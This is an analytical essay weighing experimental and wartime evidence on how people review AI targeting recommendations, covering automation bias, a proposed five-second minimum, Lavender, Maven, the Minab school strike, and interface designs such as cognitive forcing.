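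In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people chose enemy targets and matched them with friendly units. Reliable software made their decisions faster, which helps explain why commanders want it. When software that was usually right made a mistake, accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. The experiment varied the kind of help and its reliability and measured speed as an outcome, so it does not show what a shorter deadline would do.

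Boussemart and colleagues varied how much time people had to plan. Their 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assigned Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the software for a plan. The software's plan would satisfy the fixed rules but usually would not be the best one possible. In the easier scenario, participants had five minutes. The harder scenario began the same way, but after three and a half minutes, new orders reversed the missions' priorities, and participants had 90 seconds to plan again.

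The odds that participants would use the software more often were about twice as high in the harder scenario, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 3.4 times. Their overall performance did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that time pressure increased the use of automation, but the short deadline always came with reversed orders. Someone whose plan has just become useless has a reason to ask for a new one, even with an hour left. A third scenario, with reversed orders and plenty of time, would have separated the two explanations.

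The participant who did best under pressure accepted the software's plan as good enough, then swapped one pair of missiles, so asking for a plan was not a mistake in this task. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Pressure can therefore also stop people from using help they have to ask for. On an approval interface, the recommendation is already on the screen, and following it takes less thought than ignoring it, so a deadline seems more likely to increase reliance there.

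A newer experiment has a more military setting but doesn't compare deadlines. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a carrier group in a computer game. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to use for attack, and every player had 30 seconds to decide. The advisers were well trained in the medium and hard games but poorly trained in the easy ones. A player who followed the advice more in a hard game might therefore have been responding to the pressure or to the better advice.

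The aircraft survey by Horowitz and Kahn could not isolate the effect of deadlines either. No published experiment appears to have given trained officers the same mix of sound and mistaken strike recommendations under different deadlines or queue lengths.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The clearest recent comparison comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown.

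Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0 (the expert kept their original estimate) to 1 (the expert adopted the software's). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

The researchers counted automation bias separately. The experts' estimates mattered most around 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a type of genetic test. An error counted as automation bias if an expert's estimate was on the correct side of that threshold when working alone, but on the wrong side, along with the software's, when assisted. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

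| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The top row shows that the experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so relying a little more on the software may have been sensible. With the software's help, they were more accurate on average in ten seconds than they had been alone with no countdown.

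The larger errors in the bottom row are weak evidence for Rosbach and colleagues' view that time pressure made automation bias more severe. Each average comes from only 19 cases with widely scattered errors, and a rough calculation suggests that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The equal counts don't rule out an effect either, since an experiment of this size could have missed a true change of about four percentage points in either direction.

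The 7% figure could understate or overstate the software's effect. Its denominator includes cases where the software's advice was on the correct side of the line and could not have caused this error, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice, and no group repeated the task alone to measure this.

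Earlier research is mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. They also point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because of a countdown. A countdown cuts the time for every image equally, while a pathologist with many cases can save time on the easy ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about approving a strike on a fleeting target than about approving a long list of buildings.

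### The five-second proposal

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. In a longer paper, ARI calls five seconds a "deliberately conservative minimum" and says that people need training and a well-designed interface as well as time.

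ARI bases the five-second figure on three claims: people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, extra time helps less after about seven seconds, and a ten-second delay can do real harm in combat. Five seconds falls well within these limits, but the studies behind them measured different things.

The limits of three and seven seconds come from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated motorway videos lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Errors in the number of cars levelled off at about 7 seconds and errors in their positions at about 12. Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

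None of the videos lasted 5 seconds, and the published effect sizes show that estimates of the number of cars and their positions improved only slightly between 3 and 7 seconds. The study therefore offers little reason to choose a time between the two. If an officer needs to know where a target is heading, the results for speed would suggest a minimum of 20 seconds or more.

Other driving studies give the proposal some support. Lu and colleagues cite one in which few drivers got safely through a hazard with two seconds' warning, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, which they also describe, drivers needed at least eight seconds before they could spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. Five seconds is therefore too short for some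 tasks.

Lu and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend a single warning time, because the time people need depends so much on the complexity of the traffic. They add that their results may underestimate the time needed. Their participants came from an engineering university, knew what they would have to reproduce and were not doing anything else. The participants also made no driving decisions and had unlimited time to place the cars after the video ended. ARI's five seconds would have to cover both understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

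Five seconds is probably less adequate for reviewing a strike than for driving. A driver can see most of what matters through the windows and mirrors, but the officer reviewing the truck may need to open another file or ask an analyst a question. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, five seconds is enough to read 20 words.

A more basic problem with ARI's ten-second limit is that it comes from an experiment on outdated map positions. In an experiment by Bryant and Smith (2011), published as *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support*, people played an infantry soldier in a computer simulation. They had to shoot enemies but not friendly soldiers, and they could call up a map showing where the friendly soldiers were. In rounds where the positions on the map were ten seconds out of date, players shot significantly more friendly soldiers,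 even when the researchers had told them about the lag, but they hit about as many enemies.

Those ten seconds were the age of the information, not time the players spent reviewing it, so the experiment does not show that ten seconds of review does harm. It does show that old data is dangerous, which is a good reason to keep the picture live during any compulsory wait and to let the officer cancel until the wait ends. Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", although it matched a target for updating such maps in earlier military exercises.

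ARI's account of the Patriot shootdowns counts against its five-second minimum. ARI writes that the operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, which was too little to assess and override the system. If ten seconds was too little for a trained operator, five would not be enough either. The British board put the operator's time at about a minute. ARI concedes that its minimum would not have fixed the problem and says only that it "can make a fix possible".

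The evidence supports only the claim that people can do little useful review of an unfamiliar scene in a second or two. It does not support setting five seconds, or any other fixed time, for approving strikes. An officer who has followed a truck all morning may need only a moment to confirm that nothing has changed, but one who has just opened the record may need several minutes.

The proposed rule would require at least five seconds between a recommendation and the engagement, but it wouldn't require anyone to spend that time checking. An officer could approve after one second and look away for the other four. In the Pentagon's demonstration of Maven, the top-ranked vehicle needed more than four minutes to reach its target, so that strike would have met the rule however quickly the user clicked. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would also meet it, since each person in a 20-person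 cell would have 72 seconds per decision. The rule would mainly affect systems that recommend a target and fire almost at once.

The military objection is also strongest for those same systems. ARI acknowledges that a five-second minimum will put US forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. It replies that US forces already face delays from slow networks and limited computing power, and that Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. This only partly answers the objection, because a mandatory wait could add to existing delays.

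The effect of a five-second delay depends on the target. ARI gives the example of a naval officer whose screen shows a fast attack boat closing on an aircraft carrier group. At 40 knots, the boat would cover about 100 metres in five seconds, which would rarely decide the outcome. An incoming missile covers far more, and ARI exempts systems that intercept weapons already in flight. These include Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, and the guns and missiles that shoot down incoming artillery and mortar fire.

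The exemption depends on distinguishing weapons from the vehicles that carry them, which is hard to do with drones. A drone that explodes on impact is much like a missile, while one that drops a grenade and flies home is more like an aircraft. A defender may not know which kind is approaching until it is too late to wait for approval. Unless lawmakers settled such cases in advance, commanders would settle them by using the waiver.

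ARI would let operational commanders waive the minimum when a mission required it, as long as someone notified Congress. The waiver makes the rule easier for the armed forces to accept, but it could leave people with the least protection in a fast-moving war, when commanders would have the most reason to use it.

The better argument for the proposal is that it would make human involvement the default, so commanders would have to justify removing it instead of critics having to justify keeping it. That argument does not depend on what people can understand in five seconds. Congress could achieve the same thing by requiring a person to approve each strike, with the same exemptions and waivers, and letting the review time depend on the target.

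## How targets were approved in recent wars

Real wars have the long queues and hard deadlines that most of the experiments lacked, but armed forces have published almost nothing about what their approvers looked at. The evidence comes mainly from journalists, who often rely on anonymous sources, and from counts of the dead. Much of it concerns the intelligence behind a strike or the rules that allowed it, and only a little the approval interface.

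### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about approval speed comes from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of AI targeting systems from serving during the war in Gaza. They said that one of these systems, Lavender, scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day.

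In those 20 seconds, the officer checked that the target was a man, which was quick to tell from the person's voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant the software had made a mistake. Abraham's sources said commanders allowed this brief check about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a score.

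If this account is accurate, what officers checked mattered more than how long they took. Lavender reportedly marked some people by mistake, including police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name. Suppose that 100 marked people include 10 mistakes, and that 8 of those 10 are men. Checking whether each voice is male removes the two women and leaves 8 mistakes among 98 people, even if the officer listens to each voice for ten minutes.

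The 20 seconds also covered only one step of the human work behind a strike. Someone still had to find the target's home, choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians it would kill, though these later steps could hardly correct a mistaken name.

The Israeli military disputed the report. In a statement to *The Guardian*, which published its own account of the same interviews, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The statement contradicts the six officers on whether the software predicted who was a militant. It conflicts less with what they said about speed, because the directives describe what officers are supposed to do, while the officers described what happened. Six people who chose to talk to a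 journalist cannot show how common the practice was, and the military has not published records that would.

Later accounts put more weight on commanders' rules. In December 2024, *The New York Times* published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. It described an order from 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, far more than they could usually risk in earlier conflicts. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. *The Washington Post* reported the same week that the military had also reduced the evidence it required to back up a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one.

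Abraham's sources described another threshold, for counting someone as a militant, and said it moved during the war. An approver doesn't control a setting like this and may not know about it. If a commander lowers the cut-off from 80 to 70, the extra names appear on the same screen in the same format, but they are weaker cases on average. An officer who applies the rules perfectly will approve more mistaken strikes than before.

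These accounts contain very little about the screen, such as whether the officer could see the score or whether rejecting a name took longer than approving it. Officers could also have approved targets this way without automation bias. An officer who checks only the target's sex because commanders ask for nothing more is following instructions, and may distrust the software as much as the soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* did. If anyone relied on Lavender more than its accuracy warranted, it was primarily the commanders who decided that a tenth of the names could be wrong. A better interface might have led some officers to object, but it would not have changed the commanders' instructions.

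### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Nobody appears to dispute the target count, but it does not measure how long each review took.

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. But 14 people working at a time could spend 20 minutes on each target and finish in a day, since the reviews would take about 333 hours in total. With eight-hour shifts, that means 42 people, which is not many for a command running a war. If five specialists each needed 20 minutes with every target, the command would need about 70 people working at any moment.

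The United States chose when to attack, so its staff could have prepared and reviewed many of the targets before the day of the strikes. Two people working eight hours a day could have reviewed 1,000 targets in three weeks, spending 20 minutes on each. The total is therefore consistent with both careful review and no review at all.

It is also unclear how much time staff had to review each target in the later weeks. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, five people working round the clock could spend 20 minutes on each. However, staff probably had less warning of these targets than of the first thousand. Klare writes that, after an attack, the software can go through damage reports and draw up new target lists within minutes. The time to review each strike could therefore have fallen even if there were fewer strikes a day.

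Claims about Maven's speed are mostly about the work done before a review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". CSIS also cites an anonymous official's estimate, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and large language models added a fivefold gain.

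If the two gains multiply and apply only to finding targets, a staff that used to propose 20 targets a day could now propose 1,000. Its reviewers would need 50 times as many hours or have to spend one-fiftieth as long on each target. Central Command has not published how many reviewers it had, so outsiders cannot tell whether it added hours or shortened reviews.

### The school in Minab

Also on the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher; Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives at least 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war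 crime. It also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

For the first six months, little of the public evidence concerned software. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial US inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Turse wrote on 11 March of a "targeting error". The same day, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime".

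In a May article, Klare called AI's role unclear but also wrote that, in Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is much stronger than anything the officials had told the *Times*.

At that stage, it was unclear whether Maven was involved. It had been used elsewhere in the campaign, but planners could have taken the site from an old list that no AI system had touched. The lack of any official mention of Maven did not rule it out.

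More specific claims appeared in September. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. EconoTimes summarises a more detailed investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the internal review. The two reports may rely on the same sources, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

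The first problem was outdated data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, and military records still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An outdated record could mislead even a staff working entirely on paper. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the military's databases did not show that the embassy had moved.

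Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. They also said the software had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg described the software as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

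If Maven's recommendation rested on the old record, it added no new evidence, but an officer could easily have counted it as a second source. Suppose an officer first thinks a building is as likely to be civilian as military. A record that makes military use four times as likely as civilian use raises the officer's estimate that the building is military to 80%. If the officer then counts the software's recommendation as an independent source of the same strength, the estimate rises to 94%, although nobody has looked at the building again. An interface that displayed the source and date behind each recommendation could make this mistake less likely.

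The human review is the least documented part. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes presents this as his own assessment and does not report what the approver saw. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. A specialist who asked for a recent photograph might have prevented the attack, regardless of what the approver's screen showed.

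Officials blamed human error in March, and insiders later blamed too much confidence in Maven. These explanations partly overlap, because an officer who accepts a recommendation without checking it has made a human error, and also an error of commission. But the officials were steering attention away from technology, and the later accounts contradict them about its role.

It is still unknown whether the interface's design contributed. No public account establishes whether Central Command had turned on the target board's warnings about old intelligence, whether one appeared for the school, or how anyone responded to it. If no warning appeared, the system's design or configuration needs fixing, but adding another warning would achieve little if staff were already dismissing them.

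Lack of time is not an obvious excuse, because a school building does not move and the United States had picked the date. However, the public accounts do not establish when the site entered the target list. Staff had time to order a new picture if it entered weeks before the war, but they may not have if Maven added it hours before the attack.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. As with the Kabul strike, the benefit depends on whether the software uses outside evidence, such as new images, or only rereads the same database. Staff who trusted the first recommendation too much might also trust the verification software's approval of it.

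The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Democratic senators demanded the results in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections. The elections were in early November, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published anything by early December. The evidence for Maven's part in the strike is therefore stronger than it was in the spring, but it still comes from detailed anonymous accounts rather than an official finding.

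### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether software makes strikes more or less harmful overall. To look for a broader pattern, the journalist Namir Shabibi used records of alleged US strikes in Somalia kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. He compared the two years before December 2017, when Manson had reported that Maven reached a US special forces base in Somalia, with the two years after. His investigation was published on 18 November 2026 as *Maven's dawn* by Airwars and as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* by The Intercept.

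Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the main figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

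Most of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from the higher toll per strike.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain than the rise in deaths, because it is based on only about nine strikes (one in seven of 64). By a rough calculation, the true change in the risk per strike is between a fall of 4 percentage points and a rise of 17, so chance alone could explain the observed rise.

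The larger problem is that the rules changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. The designation reportedly removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure noncombatants, although the White House would neither confirm nor deny this. Shabibi acknowledges the change and adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

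The rules were loosened nine months before Maven arrived, so those months fall in the "before" period. A month-by-month count would help separate the two effects by showing whether strikes and deaths began to rise in the spring of 2017 or only after December. An early rise would be evidence against Maven as the main cause. A later rise would be more consistent with Maven's influence, though commanders may also have taken months to make full use of the looser rules.

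The study's main conclusion is that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who claim it did, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, because the number of civilians who would have died without it is unknown. Under the looser rules, it might have been 60 in those two years, or 100. The investigation calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

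The study also has little bearing on approval interfaces. Early Maven was mainly computer vision that marked objects in drone footage, and Palantir became the main partner only after Google withdrew in 2018. The people who approved strikes in Somalia in the first months of the "after" period therefore probably did not use anything like the target board in the Pentagon's 2026 demonstration.

The models' accuracy may have mattered more than the interface's layout in those years. Manson reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects, and sometimes fewer than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

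The software's role is clearer in another case Shabibi describes. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he was a farm labourer on his way home with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

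If Barakat's account is true, the software may have made no mistake, since it detected a vehicle that was there. The fatal error was judging the people inside to be a threat, and nothing in the published account suggests that this judgement came from Maven. But the detection drew the commander's attention to a car that nobody would otherwise have attacked. A correct label can contribute to a wrongful strike if a person takes "detected" to mean "hostile", which is more likely when the system exists to find enemies.

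### Warnings in Washington

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was apparently the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a notice from the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission.

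The warning combines two ideas, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that software proposes targets faster than people can authenticate them, which depends on staffing, because 14 reviewers can authenticate 14 times as many targets as one. The second is that approvers may not have real control even when they have plenty of time, because they see only what the software and its databases supply. The reports from Minab fit the second idea better, because an officer who spent an hour with a file that listed the school as a Guard facility might well have approved the strike.

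Testimony of this kind is informed opinion about a risk. It is credible if the witnesses know how targeting staffs work, but it does not measure how long reviews took or how many errors reviewers caught.

### The logs that would settle the matter

Armed forces probably already hold much of the missing evidence. Palantir's target board records every change to a target's card, so if the school in Minab had a card, Central Command should be able to see who moved the card and when. The table lists the disputed questions and the records that would help most in answering them.

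| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did officers in Gaza check more than a target's sex? | The files and recordings each officer opened before approving, with times |
| Did looser thresholds let in more mistaken targets? | Every change to Lavender's cut-off and to the evidence rules, with later findings about who the targets were |
| How much review did the first 1,000 targets in Iran get? | The date each target entered the list, and every review of it before the strike |
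| Could staff see that the record of the Minab school was old? | A copy of the approver's screen, with image dates, any warning and the user's response |
| Did Maven change the risk to civilians in Somalia? | A list of the strikes that began with a Maven detection, and what the software had marked |

Analysts would need records of both the approved strikes and the recommendations that staff rejected or sent back. Without the latter, analysts could not tell whether staff had filtered out bad targets or approved every target they saw. They would also have to interview some of the reviewers, because logs do not capture in-person conversations.

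Records of what each target really was are the hardest to obtain. Investigating a random sample of targets could reveal mistakes that accident investigations miss because nobody reported them, such as a strike on an empty warehouse that the software had labelled a barracks. If a team investigated a random 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found 15 mistakes, it could estimate the overall error rate at 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. It could then compare the reviews behind those 15 strikes with those behind the other 285.

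The Pentagon could publish some of this information without exposing any target. Congress could ask how many recommendations Maven made in the first 24 hours, how many of those staff rejected, and how often a reviewer opened a second source before approving. Representative Jason Crow's October letter to the defence secretary asked for the status of the Minab investigation and a publication date, and a similar letter could request these figures. Even a rejection count of zero would mean little without a random sample of the strikes to compare it with.

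## Tests of interfaces meant to improve review

Logs could show where reviewers failed in Gaza or Minab, but not whether a different screen would have helped them. Testing that requires showing people the same wrong advice on different screens. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2021, but nearly always with civilians and with tasks such as choosing meals.

### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI

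Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist or take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people follow or ignore the software based on a general view of how good it is, rather than weighing each recommendation. A design that interrupts this habit should make people consider each case.

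The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave correct advice three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

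Some participants saw the advice immediately with an explanation, and some of these also saw a confidence score when the system was unsure. In three other designs, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
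| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions.

Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the rest, where the AI was right. A drop that small could be chance, but it is also what one would expect, since people who think twice about advice will sometimes reject good advice.

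Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment cannot show which works best. Participants found these designs more complex. The people who did best when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less, so a military that chose an interface by user preference could end up with a less effective one.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

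Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional measure that uses only the advice and the final answer. If the advice was wrong and the final answer was wrong too, it counts as over-reliance. A newer approach also uses the person's first answer, and ignores cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. It produces two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.
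- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep the right answer when the AI was wrong.

Data from *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. The study's 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then after seeing an AI system's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of support. The table counts their answers before and after they saw the suggestion.

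| First answer | AI suggestion | Ended up right | Ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 281 |
| Right | Wrong | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

On the traditional measure, people over-relied on 358 of the 486 wrong suggestions, or 74%. But in 264 of those 358 cases, they had been wrong before seeing the suggestion. Relative self-reliance was 109 out of 203, or 54%, so people abandoned 46% of their right answers after a wrong suggestion. Relative AI reliance was 200 out of 481, or 42%.

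The AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy only from 65% to 68%, although the AI alone was right 78% of the time. Participants would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, as the reviewer who approves all 1,000 strikes does.

The newer rates can be calculated only if officers record their own answer before they see the label, and a targeting screen that shows the label from the start doesn't collect that answer. If an officer approves a strike on a grain lorry labelled as a launcher, you can't tell from the log whether the label misled the officer or the officer would have mistaken the lorry for a launcher anyway.

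### Judging before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. A targeting officer who sees the software's label first may never form a view of their own. If they have already written "grain lorry", they will notice when the software's label is "rocket launcher".

Answering before seeing a suggestion gives only limited protection, as Holbrook's experiments showed. Everyone in the diabetes experiment answered first, but wrong suggestions still led them to abandon nearly half of their right answers.

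Asking officers for their own answer before they see the software's adds a full extra judgement for every target and may make them more stubborn. In the diabetes experiment, people stayed wrong in 58% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. One participant wrote of the last round, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase." The best reason to ask for a first answer may be that a unit could use the record of those answers to measure whether the software was helping.

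### A forced wait

A delay gives people time to form their own view, but they may not use it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking. Its 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group could discuss the topic with an AI assistant from the start, but the assistant would not write text for them until their draft contained a position and a supporting claim. For another group, this writing help became available after the same delay as for a matched person in the first group, whatever the draft contained.

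Of the 60 people in the equal-wait group who received the feature before they finished, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting claim, including 16 whose page was empty. Some may have been reading or thinking, which the timer could not detect.

Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages, four of which contained planted errors, without AI help. People who had earned access took 17.4 minutes on average, against 20.3 for the equal-wait group, with no significant difference in accuracy. This is modest support for making people do some work rather than just wait. The evidence is weaker because Su and colleagues recruited the equal-wait group separately, and a timer fault kept the feature from 14 of its 94 members. Across all groups, people caught only 49% of the planted errors, although they had the source material and no time limit.

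Participants who had to earn access spent almost five minutes longer on their essays than people with an unrestricted chatbot, and saved about the same amount of time when checking the passages.

A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 targets would take more than eight hours of staff time. In the meal experiment, the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image, so participants had a reason to be patient. Officers who used a program every day would soon realize that the delay was artificial.

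### Questions the user must answer

A question can direct attention to something the user would have skipped. In the diabetes experiment, one group answered the AI's questions about its suggestion. Another group had to rate their own confidence and guess the AI's confidence level. Neither group became significantly more accurate.

With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Chen and colleagues also contradict themselves, reporting in one place that the AI's questions improved reliance and in another that the questions reduced it.

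One participant's comment suggests that questions might lead people to doubt the AI when it is wrong. The AI "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate", although there clearly was none, and the participant began to doubt it. A question such as "Are these launch tubes?" could likewise show a reviewer that the software had mistaken the ladder for launch tubes. But participants rated the questions as less easy and less useful than written explanations, and each question takes time to read and answer.

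### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help a reviewer decide where to spend time. This works only if the score is well calibrated, so that about 85 of every 100 trucks labeled as launchers with a score of 85% are launchers. Even then, it doesn't help the reviewer catch a wrong label with a high score.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether confidence scores help. In the diabetes experiment, people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate and got better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. In the meal experiment, adding a score to an explanation did no better than the explanation alone. Raees and Papangelis include displaying the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

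One possible reason is that the diabetes screen also displayed an estimate of the user's confidence. A score of 70% is more informative to someone who knows they are right half the time on similar cases. The groups were small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Scores cost almost no time to read. Their main danger is anchoring.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

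An explanation is supposed to let people check the software's reasoning. This works only if the explanation contains something they can compare with the evidence and they make the comparison.

The meal experiment met the first condition. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so when the AI was wrong, people could have caught the error by noticing that the main source of carbohydrate was visible on the plate but missing from the list. Even so, people who saw the advice immediately were right in only 8% of those cases.

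A meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people did better with AI advice and explanations than with no support, but little better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference on average.

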